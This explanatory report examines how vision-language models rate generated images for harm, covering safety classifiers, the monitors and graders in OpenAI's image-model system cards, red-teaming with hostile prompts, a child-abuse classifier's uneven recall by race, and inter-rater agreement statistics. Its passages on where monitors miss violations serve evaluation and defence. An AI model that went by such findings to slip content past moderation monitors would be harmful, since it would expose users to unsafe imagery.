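# Reliability of vision-language models as raters of harmful generated imagery

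## How does a vision-language model rate an image for harm?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots that can describe a photograph use one. Companies that build image generators, which turn a written request (a prompt) into a picture, also use these models to check whether a picture breaks a rule. They give the model the picture and the rule, and the model acts as a rater, meaning any person or model that assigns a harm label or score to an image.

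The main reason to have a model rate images for harm is volume. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, or more than 6,000 every second, which is too many for any workforce to review. Reviewing harmful images also harms the people who do it. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that automated classifiers spare investigators some of the mental strain of viewing abuse images in bulk. How much to trust a model's ratings depends partly on how it produces them.

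### From picture to decision

ShieldGemma 2, a small open model from Google for moderating images, is a useful example because *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) gives the exact wording the developers use. Suppose the model is rating a generated picture of a wounded soldier. The rating starts from a policy, the written rules that define which images count as harmful. Under Google's default rule on violence, an image "shall not contain content that depicts shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", for example excessive gore or the moment of death.

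The prompt wraps the policy in an instruction that gives the model the role of a policy expert, tells it to follow the policy's wording without adding interpretation, and ends by asking whether the image violates the policy. The model must start its answer with Yes or No. Each request contains this text, the image, and only one policy, so a developer with three policies sends three requests.

ShieldGemma 2 does not receive the prompt that produced the image, but some other raters do. The rater described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* checks both the prompt and the finished image, and OpenAI trained it to reason about what the user intended.

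A vision-language model can rate an image in several ways, the simplest of which is to label it safe or unsafe. LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) returns a label, a harm category and a written reason. People labelled its training images on a finer scale, from "highly unsafe" through "moderately unsafe" and "barely safe" to "generally safe", because a mistake at either extreme usually does more damage than one in the middle.

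A yes-or-no answer can also yield a probability. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and Google's team turns the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{Y}^{1/T} + \alpha}{p_{Y}^{1/T} + p_{N}^{1/T} + 2\alpha}$$

Here p_Y and p_N are the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No", T controls the contrast between them, and α moves the score towards 0.5. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, then with T at 1 and α at 0 the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Raising α to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.70.

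The user then has to choose a threshold. With the same score, the picture of the wounded soldier is a violation at a threshold of 0.5 but is allowed at 0.8. Google leaves this choice to the user because a children's app and a news archive would reasonably need different thresholds.

A cutoff of 0.5 is not always neutral. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked a large general model whether pictures showed injuries that meant imminent death. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, another name for a vision-language model.) Many pictures that did show such injuries scored below 0.5. The researchers attribute this to the model's training data, which led it to assign such content a low probability before it had processed the picture.

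### Counting right and wrong ratings

Testers check a rater by comparing its answers with reference labels, which are the answers they treat as correct. These labels usually come from a majority or consensus of people. Google's figures for ShieldGemma 2 on sexual content are enough to reconstruct the counts. The test set held about 500 images, 39% of them violations.

| | Harmful by reference label | Harmless by reference label | Total |
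|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 175 | 25 | 200 |
| Rater leaves it | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 195 | 305 | 500 |

Recall is the share of truly harmful images that the rater flags, which is 175 of 195, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are truly harmful, which is 175 of 200, or about 88%. Specificity is the share of harmless images that the rater does not flag, which is 280 of 305, or 92%. Prevalence is the share of harmful images in the whole set, which is 39%. Lowering the threshold moves images from the middle row to the top row, so recall rises or stays the same while specificity falls or stays the same.

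Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of images that are harmful. If a rater with 90% recall and about 92% specificity sees 10,000 images, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 90 of those but also flags about 810 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision is only 10%. Precision measured on a test set with many harmful images is therefore a poor guide to precision in a product where they are rare, even if recall and specificity stay the same.

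A single recall figure can also hide differences between racial groups. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on a model's performance and limits, for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

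### What counts as harm, and what the pixels can show

Lists of harm categories differ in length, but nearly all include sexual content, violence, self-harm and hate. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) took eleven categories from an OpenAI content policy: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Helff and colleagues used nine, separating nudity from sexual content and including animal cruelty. Definitions of hate often include stereotypes, as does the one Qu and colleagues adopted.

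Some categories of harm are largely visible, since a rater can see exposed genitals or an open wound. Hate is harder to recognize because the meaning of a symbol or caricature depends on context outside the image. OpenAI's free moderation model reflects this difference. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model checks both text and images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but only text for hate, harassment and advice on illicit acts.

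Qu and colleagues measured a similar gap across eight classifiers using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. F1 averaged close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Even the best model they tested, GPT-4V, missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. Self-harm may be hard to classify because the same object can appear in harmless and harmful images. For example, a razor blade on the edge of a bath could be part of an advertisement or suggest self-harm.

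Rating images one at a time cannot reveal a stereotype whose harm comes from the whole set. One picture of a male doctor is unremarkable, but a generator that draws a man every time someone asks for a doctor is at fault.

Whether an image should be allowed depends on context, even when it shows plain nudity. Helff and colleagues give the examples of medical and educational images, and of cannabis, which is legal in some countries and not in others. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They wrote 28 policies for settings such as family products, journalism and medical education, and paired each of 265 images with several combinations of them. For 262 of the images, the correct answer was "block" under some combinations and "pass" under others. They conclude, convincingly, that acceptability depends on both the image and the policy in force.

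The text that accompanies an image can also change its rating. NVIDIA's developer tutorial *Add Multimodal Content Safety Using a Vision Model as LLM-as-a-Judge* treats the same photograph of a handgun as safe when the user asks what colour the surface under the object is, and as unsafe when the user asks how the object could bring in a higher salary without hard work. Words inside the picture matter as well. Google's team explicitly excludes harmless photographs that become harmful through their captions from ShieldGemma 2's scope.

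### Three uses of a rating

Developers use ratings in live products, when testing a generator, and when deciding whether to release one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) discusses all three uses.

In its product, OpenAI uses a model called a monitor to check inputs and finished images, and to block those it judges to be in violation before the user sees them. The monitor has to be quick, and its mistakes either let a harmful image through or block an innocent request.

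To test its image generator, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to draw out forbidden pictures and had a separate model, the grader, count the violations. With no user waiting, OpenAI could run the grader at high reasoning effort and take the consensus of ten judgements. The grader judged 685 of 3,112 pictures from the standard mode, or 22%, to be in violation. OpenAI found that the live monitor would have caught 598 of those 685, a recall of 87.3%.

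The reference label in that calculation came from a model. If the grader and the monitor both miss some type of harmful picture, pictures of that type are not counted among the 685, and measured recall does not fall. OpenAI partly acknowledges this in its card for Images 2.5, which lists possible errors in the automated labels as a limitation.

The decision to release a model depends on results totaled over many pictures. A release gate is a rule that allows or blocks a release depending on a measured result. A hypothetical gate might require that fewer than 1% of hostile prompts lead to a harmful picture being shown to the user. OpenAI's test would have met that threshold, since 27 of the 3,112 pictures (0.9%) remained after the prompt filter and the monitor were applied. OpenAI published its results with the release but did not name a threshold that would have blocked it.

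### Three generations of automated raters

The earliest widely used raters were fixed classifiers, small models with a built-in definition of harm. Qu and colleagues describe how these classifiers work. Many use CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a shared space, where a program can measure how close an image is to a phrase. Q16 compares each image with two learned points in that space, one for morally positive content and one for negative. The safety checker of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, defines 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude". NudeNet does not use CLIP. Its developers trained it from scratch on real photographs, and it performs worse on AI-generated images, which have their own styles and layouts.

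A fixed classifier must be retrained before it can apply a new rule. Wang and colleagues tested several on about 1,400 generated images, half of which broke one of the very specific rules the team had written. Q16 caught around 30% of the violations and the Stable Diffusion checker caught 26%. The test was harsh, since one of the rules forbids any picture of a person taking a shower, which these classifiers were not trained to flag.

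Developers next built tuned models by training vision-language models further on safety examples, with the policy as part of the input. To make LlavaGuard depend on the policy text, Helff and colleagues took images labeled "unsafe", rewrote the policy to permit the category in question, and changed the label to "safe". Google replaced more of the human work by having a larger model, Gemini 2 Flash, produce ShieldGemma 2's training labels. Later tuned models include Meta's Llama Guard 4, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists among current guard models, and SafeGuard-VL, the model in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026).

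In the newest approach, a developer writes the policy into the prompt of a general model, with no special training, and asks for a verdict. Early attempts were clumsy. Qu and colleagues had to train a second model to sort the long replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and one of their prompts told the models to forget their own definition of unsafe images. The wording of the question still matters a good deal. The approach is appealing because a developer can change the policy by editing a text file. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* gives the same reason for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, a model trained to apply written policies. The company can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

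All three approaches were in use in 2026, sometimes within one company. OpenAI released its classifier for child abuse images in November, still offered its 2024 moderation model with fixed categories, and used a model that reads written policies as the monitor in its image products. The monitor falls between a tuned model and a general one, because it reasons about policies but also has its own safety training.

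Song and colleagues compared the newer kinds on their test of shifting policies. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 were right about 51% of the time, no better than chance. Among general models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 57%, GPT-5.4 68% and Gemini 3 Flash 74%, while people reached 89%. The researchers' own tuned model scored 78% overall. It beat Gemini by 86% to 70% on policies like those in its training, but lost by 70% to 78% on policies that were new to it. It also took about a sixth of a second per answer, compared with six seconds for Gemini, which partly explains why companies still use small tuned models.

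### Reliability and validity

Reliability means that the same image gets the same rating when the rater sees it again or when another rater sees it. It doesn't guarantee validity, which means that the ratings track the harm they are supposed to measure. For example, a rater that flags every image is perfectly reliable, but its ratings are useless because they don't distinguish harmful images from harmless ones.

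In the labels behind Song and colleagues' test, near-perfect agreement among models did not bring near-perfect agreement with people. Three models each filled in 53 factual fields per image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and fixed rules then turned the facts into verdicts. The models agreed unanimously on 97.5% of the fields, but people who judged the images without seeing the verdicts matched them only 88% to 90% of the time. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since the first covers individual fields and the second covers verdicts. Most pictures contain no cannabis and no scam text, so much of the unanimity could be expected by chance, which is why researchers prefer statistics that subtract chance agreement. The mismatch with people also doesn't prove the models wrong, because a person applying seven policies at once will sometimes make mistakes.

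Human reference labels have the same weakness. In *UnsafeBench*, two of the researchers labelled each image and a third broke ties. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

Making a rule more reliable can make it less valid. Wang and colleagues took a rule against people in swimwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way" and replaced that phrase with an angle of more than 90 degrees. Accuracy rose from 74% to 98% on a set of about 100 images for each rule. A model can estimate an angle far more consistently than it can judge suggestiveness. But the new rule can prohibit an image of a swimmer stretching beside the pool, while it allows a sexualised pose with the legs at 80 degrees.

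Repeating the question has a similar limit. Taking the consensus of ten judgements, as OpenAI does, removes mistakes that vary between runs but not mistakes the grader makes every time.

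## How do developers use automated image ratings before release?

When OpenAI releases an image generator, it publishes a system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards. Much of what the public knows about how the company rates images before release comes from these cards.

In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and had outside testers try to make it produce prohibited images, a practice called red teaming. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company turned those attempts into automated tests. One score measured how well the system avoided producing unsafe images, and another measured how well it avoided refusing harmless requests. OpenAI also compared the results of automated attacks with those from the human testers. This comparison can show whether machine-written prompts are as hard to withstand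 as human ones, but not whether a model and a person would give the same image the same label.

### From 3,112 pictures to 27

In the main safety test in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, a grader judged 685 of 3,112 pictures from the standard mode to be violations, based on the consensus of ten verdicts. The grader can only judge pictures that were generated, so hostile prompts that the product would normally refuse must also have reached the generator.

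The product has two layers of safeguards: a prompt filter, which would have stopped 529 of the 685 pictures, and a monitor, which would have stopped 598. At least 442 of the pictures would have been caught by both. OpenAI ran the same test on thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
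| Judged to be violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the monitor only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt filter only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The two layers mostly fail on different pictures, which is the reason to have both. If their misses were unrelated, about 20 violations would get past both layers in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were 27 and 58.

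The modes look equally safe in the last row but reach that result differently. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn hostile requests into harmless pictures, so it produced too few violations on the first run of 3,112 prompts to measure recall, and OpenAI repeated prompts to collect more. But each violation was about three times as likely to get past the safeguards as one from standard mode. Recall fell from 87% in standard mode to 77% in thinking mode for the monitor, and from 77% to 48% for the prompt filter. OpenAI doesn't explain the fall. Probably the thinking model had already made the obvious requests harmless, which left the subtle ones for the safeguards.

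The results don't show how many harmless pictures the safeguards would have blocked. The grader passed 2,427 of the standard-mode pictures, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the monitor's specificity without knowing how many of those it would have blocked. A monitor that blocked every picture would score perfectly on every measure in the table. The 2025 tests did include a score for unnecessary refusals.

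OpenAI also doesn't define "consensus", and the definition matters a lot for borderline pictures. Suppose the grader calls a picture a violation 70% of the time. The picture has about an 85% chance of counting as a violation if six votes out of ten are enough, but only about a 3% chance if all ten must agree.

OpenAI writes that it has also changed how it identifies violations, from matching pictures against a list of categories to assessing the risk of real harm. The change is sensible, since a picture can fit a category without hurting anyone. But a lower violation rate after the change might reflect the new standard rather than a safer generator.

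### Comparing a new generator with the old one

In its September 2026 card for Images 2.5, OpenAI compared two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of hostile prompts. For each prompt, either the generator produced a safe picture, the safeguards blocked the attempt, or the user would have seen an unsafe picture. The last outcome occurred for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. In the April card, the figure for Images 2.0 was 0.9%.

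The results by category are more informative than the totals. The last column below is the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and shown shares.

| Category | Images 2.0: unsafe shown | Flare: unsafe shown | Sunburst: unsafe shown | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: share of unsafe attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% | 21.9% | 95% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% | 89.1% | 99% |
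| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 11.9% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 1.93% | 0.64% | 16.3% | 96% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 22.3% | 95% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% | 9.2% | 96% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 2.54% | 1.69% | 25.4% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 3.27% | 2.86% | 10.2% | 78% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% | 23.9% | 94% |

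For sexual prompts, almost all the protection comes from the safeguards. With Sunburst, they blocked 89% of the attempts, and only about 10% of the prompts led to a safe picture. If the safeguards had missed one unsafe attempt in ten, users would have seen an unsafe picture for about 9% of these prompts. The safeguards were weakest on wrongdoing. Few of those prompts produced anything unsafe, but they missed about a fifth of the unsafe attempts. OpenAI doesn't say why, but one reason may be that a forged receipt, for instance, looks much like a real one.

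OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits comparisons where two models receive the same prompts, to check whether the differences between models could be chance. The test counts only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes. If neither model is safer, these disagreements should split about evenly, like coin tosses. Suppose the models differed on 14 prompts, with only the old model producing an unsafe picture on ten and only the new model on four. A fair coin tossed 14 times gives a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so the result would not be evidence of an improvement by the usual 5% standard.

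None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown met that standard, overall or in any category. The fall in extremism from 2.56% to zero, for example, could come from a change in one picture out of 39. OpenAI's test therefore doesn't show whether users of Images 2.5 see fewer unsafe pictures than users of Images 2.0 did.

The other two outcomes changed measurably. The share of prompts that led to a safe picture rose from 75.2% to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, while the share of blocked attempts fell. OpenAI made 60 comparisons and did not adjust for their number. Twelve were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three at most. The rise in safe pictures and the fall in blocked attempts largely reflect the same change, but the pattern still suggests that the new generators produce fewer forbidden pictures in the first place.

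OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists a card for the model that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. Images 2.6 makes short animations as well as still images, so a rater may need to judge what happens across frames. It is also faster, producing a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. Gemini 3 Flash took about that long to reach one verdict in Song and colleagues' test, so a monitor of that speed would roughly double the wait for such an image.

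### One model's recall against another model's labels

In its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, OpenAI does not report how often its grader agrees with people. The 96.1% recall for Images 2.0 therefore measures agreement between models.

Checking a fast monitor against a slow, careful grader will expose many of the monitor's mistakes, but OpenAI's method treats every disagreement as the monitor's error. If the grader wrongly labels a harmless picture as harmful and the monitor correctly allows it, the method counts a miss. Some of the 27 pictures counted as misses may have been harmless.

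Violations that the grader misses are the more serious problem, because the recall figure excludes them. This is a reason to doubt the low figures for hate, a category in which Qu and colleagues' classifiers did poorly. A grader with the same weakness would record some hateful pictures as safe. The figure of 0.36% for all three generators might mean that they rarely produce hateful pictures, or that the grader rarely detects them.

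OpenAI lists label errors as a limitation but doesn't estimate how many there are. A few trained people could make that estimate in a matter of days by checking the grader's labels from the Images 2.0 test. They could review all 685 images it marked as violations to see how often it raises false alarms, and a random sample of the 2,427 it passed to see how often it misses violations.

### A classifier tested on real cases

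OpenAI's November 2026 model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images divides the evaluation into offline tests, online tests, results by demographic group and trials by partner companies. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that OpenAI could train and test the classifier on material from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such images.

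In the online test, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would catch about as much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as the old tool, with 48% fewer flags overall. If the old tool flagged 100 images and ten were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still find about ten, so precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. This matches OpenAI's statement that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to contain abuse.

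The partners' results sound comparable but measure different things:

- fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers, had its reviewers check the classifier's high-confidence flags. They confirmed 72% as previously unknown abuse images. This is precision, judged by people, for the flags the classifier was surest of.
- invideo AI, which makes a video generator, found that one flagged case in four led to a ban. That figure depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.
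- SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. This is recall, and for one kind of image only.

The figure from fal is the most useful here because people reviewed the images the classifier flagged and judged whether it was right. It doesn't measure how many abuse images the classifier missed, because the reviewers saw only flagged images.

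ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety tools, welcomed the card in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) as the first for any classifier of this kind. Its tools include Coop, which moderators use to review and report flagged material. ROOST notes that OpenAI reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and discloses weaker performance on the youngest children and on some demographic groups. OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. It also warns that precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on a stored test set, because precision depends on prevalence.

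The recall figures by race imply that an abuse image tagged as Black was between two and a half and four times as likely to go undetected as one from another racial group. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap will carry over to real use only if the test images resemble real ones, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect the company to investigate its causes.

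OpenAI's published gap doesn't show that its classifier is worse than its competitors', because the other developers don't publish such model cards. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for finding new abuse images. Google's Content Safety API and Safer, from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, make up the overwhelming majority of the third-party classifiers that platforms disclose using. A developer that publishes first risks criticism and perhaps legal liability for weaknesses that its competitors may share but have not revealed.

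Neither response is fully independent. ROOST connected Coop to the classifier for the launch, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST. But their praise is specific enough to check against the card, and both also point out its bad results. ROOST reports that OpenAI wants shared, independent benchmarks for these systems. ROOST has started its own research into their accuracy, led by Rebecca Portnoff.

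### Reported results and actual decisions

OpenAI measured its image generators before releasing them, but the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't show that an automated rating decided either release. Neither card contains a pass mark or describes a version that OpenAI held back because of its score.

Both versions of Images 2.5 showed users more unsafe pictures in the wrongdoing category than Images 2.0 did (2.86% and 3.27%, against 2.45%). OpenAI called regressions of this kind minor and not statistically significant, and it released both versions. If OpenAI had a release gate, then, the gate did not block every measured increase within a category.

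A human expert's rating changed the safeguards OpenAI built for Images 2.0. Before release, OpenAI prompted the generator for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biotoxins or other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed them and found a few accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then set its safeguards as if the model were highly capable in biology. It wrote a policy for such images and used the monitor to apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

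OpenAI assembled 772 images in the risk category to test the monitor on this new policy. It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its live text safeguards but doesn't give the figures. Measuring precision requires some harmless images, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 772 were harmless.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted its existing tests for language models. It told the generator to draw a picture containing its reasoning and final answer to a biology or cybersecurity question, then graded only the answer. Both versions scored below the company's thresholds for high risk, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards as a precaution.

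OpenAI comes closer to documenting a decision in the card for its child abuse image classifier, which includes a section on how it selected the version to launch. The company also limits the effect of a single rating once the classifier is in use. According to ROOST, organizations that want access must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

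## How is agreement between raters measured?

The same ratings can look good or poor depending on which agreement statistic a tester uses and which human label the tester treats as correct.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of images to which two raters give the same label. Suppose a person and a model rate the same 1,000 images. Each flags 20 as harmful, but they have only five flagged images in common. Their percent agreement is still 97%, because neither flagged 965 of the images.

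| | Person flags | Person does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Model does not flag | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a person and a model each flag 20 of the same 1,000 images as harmful, but only 5 images are flagged by both. They agree on 970 images, or 97%. But if the person is right, the model misses 15 of the 20 harmful images, and 15 of its 20 flags are false alarms. Agreement is high only because most images are harmless and neither rater flags them. By this measure, a model that flagged nothing would be the better rater, because it would agree with the person on 980 images.

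Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, if each flagged the same number of images as before but picked them at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, p_e is the agreement expected by chance, and p_1c and p_2c are the shares of images that the first and second rater put in category c. In the example, both raters would by chance flag an image 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time and leave it unflagged 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 of the time. That makes p_e 0.9608, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. The raters achieved about 23% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. The model that flags nothing gets a kappa of zero.

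Cohen's kappa suits two raters who label the same set of images. It treats them equally, so it measures agreement without assuming that either is correct.

### Does kappa understate agreement when harm is rare?

Kappa can be low even when percent agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it "highly contradictory" that kappa can be low for a rare disease when raters nearly always agree.

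Kappa can fall when the share of harmful images changes, even if the rater gets no worse. The counts for ShieldGemma 2 on sexual content, where 39% of images were harmful, give a kappa of 0.81. With the same recall and specificity but only 1% of images harmful, kappa would be about 0.16. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots this effect for two evaluators whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. Kappa drops noticeably once prevalence rises above 60%, and by symmetry it must do the same once prevalence falls below 40%.

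*Measuring agreement among several raters* describes another objection to kappa. The statistician Kilem Gwet argues that chance agreement shouldn't be estimated from all the ratings, because raters don't guess most of them. Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement for two labels at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of images the raters flag. In the example, q is 0.02 and chance agreement is about 0.04, so AC1 is 0.97.

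For rating harm, AC1 has the same problem as percent agreement. The model that flags nothing would get an AC1 of 0.98, slightly higher than the model that catches five harmful images. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case in which two raters often agree, but only on one of the two labels. Kappa is negative there, while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement. If the shared label is "harmless", the raters have never flagged the same image, so the negative kappa is more useful than the AC1.

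The low kappa in the 1,000-image example is therefore appropriate, but kappa is a poor way to compare raters tested on sets with different prevalence. Conventional cut-offs such as 0.67 and 0.80 are poorly suited to such comparisons for the same reason. They also can't be applied to AC1, because the two statistics use different scales. Publishing all four counts in the table avoids most of the dispute, since anyone can then calculate recall, precision and specificity.

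### More than two raters and more than two grades

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It suits projects in which every image gets the same number of ratings, though not necessarily from the same people. For each image i, it measures the share of rater pairs that agree:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1), \qquad \kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - \sum_c p_c^2}{1 - \sum_c p_c^2}$$

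Here n is the number of ratings per image, n_ic is the number of raters who put image i in category c, P̄ is the average of P_i over all images, and p_c is the share of all ratings in category c. If two of three raters flag an image, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so P_i is 1/3.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, because it works with any number of raters and when some of them skip images. It starts from disagreement:

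$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same image, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For yes-or-no labels, the disagreement is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they differ. In the 1,000-image example, alpha and Cohen's kappa differ by less than 0.001.

Severity grades need a further change, because some disagreements are worse than others. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight people grade 1,500 generated images as "no", "mild", "moderate" or "extreme" for each kind of harm. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between "no" and "mild" the same as one between "no" and "extreme". Weighted kappa, for two raters, gives each disagreement a penalty:

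$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

In this formula, o_ij is the share of images that the first rater grades i and the second grades j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty. The penalty is often the squared distance between the grades, so a disagreement between "no" and "extreme" carries nine times the penalty of one between "no" and "mild".

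Suppose two people grade 100 images, each uses all four grades equally often, and they give the same grade to 60 images. Ordinary kappa is 0.47 regardless of how far apart their grades are on the other 40. If all 40 disagreements are one grade apart, weighted kappa with squared penalties is 0.84. If all 40 are between the lowest grade, "no", and the highest, "extreme", it is −0.44. Alpha can use squared distances in the same way.

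A single figure for all categories can also hide a weak one. *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises checking kappa for each category separately.

### How a good ranking can give poor recall

Kappa and recall both depend on the threshold at which a model's score counts as a flag. Many researchers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless images flagged at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking.

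AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every harmful image scored between 0.3 and 0.4 and every harmless one scored below 0.2, AUC would be 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the rater would flag none of the harmful images.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation model with their human labels. On self-harm, the model's AUC was 0.95, but at a threshold of 0.5 its recall was 14.9% and its precision 93.3%. These percentages fit a model that flagged 15 images, 14 of them correctly, and missed 80 of 94 harmful ones. Percent agreement would then be about 95% and kappa 0.24, much like the invented example above. On sexual content, AUC was 0.92 and recall 30.4%.

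A developer can partly fix this problem by lowering the threshold for the category and accepting more false alarms. The new threshold needs testing on new images, because a threshold chosen for one set usually does a little worse on another. But if the AUC were near 0.5, no threshold would help much.

When harm is rare, a rater can also have a reasonably good AUC and still raise many false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve reflects these errors better, because precision falls as false alarms accumulate. Amazon's moderation tool, Rekognition, had an AUC of 0.71 on self-harm, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.13. Random scoring would give about 0.06, the share of images that showed self-harm.

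### Which human label counts as correct?

People disagree about harm too, so a tester has to decide how to turn their ratings into a reference label. Suppose three people rate 100 images, and they all agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20. A model matches the unanimous label on 76 of the 80 and the majority label on 12 of the 20.

| Reference label | Model's agreement |
|---|---|
| Unanimous images only | 95% (76 of 80) |
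| Majority vote | 88% (88 of 100) |
| Consensus after discussion, if it reverses five of the split votes | 83% to 93% |
| Each person separately | 87% (260 of 300 comparisons) |

Dropping the contested images raises the score by seven points without any change in the model. A tester might reasonably want to know how the model does on clear cases, but a real product will also include unclear ones. Discussion among raters can correct slips, such as a small symbol that two of them overlooked, but a confident rater may also sway the others.

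Comparing the model with each person separately allows people to be compared with each other in the same way. In the example, pairs of people also agree in 260 of 300 comparisons, so the model agrees with people as often as they agree among themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbot replies, makes this kind of comparison. Its model judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The figure for pairs of people comes from only 90 comparisons, too few to tell whether a gap of about two points is real.

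A majority-vote score is harder to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with the majority, so even a person would not score 100%. In the example, the average person matches the majority on 93% of images and the model matches it on 88%. This difference doesn't show that people are better than the model, because each person's own vote helped decide the majority.

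Severity grades also require researchers to choose which grades count as unsafe. Giakoumoglou and colleagues averaged the grades for each image and counted "mild" as unsafe, which classed 46% of the images from their hate prompts as hateful. Counting "mild" as safe would have lowered the figure to 28%. Averaging can also produce a grade that nobody chose. For example, two grades of "no" and two of "moderate" average to "mild".

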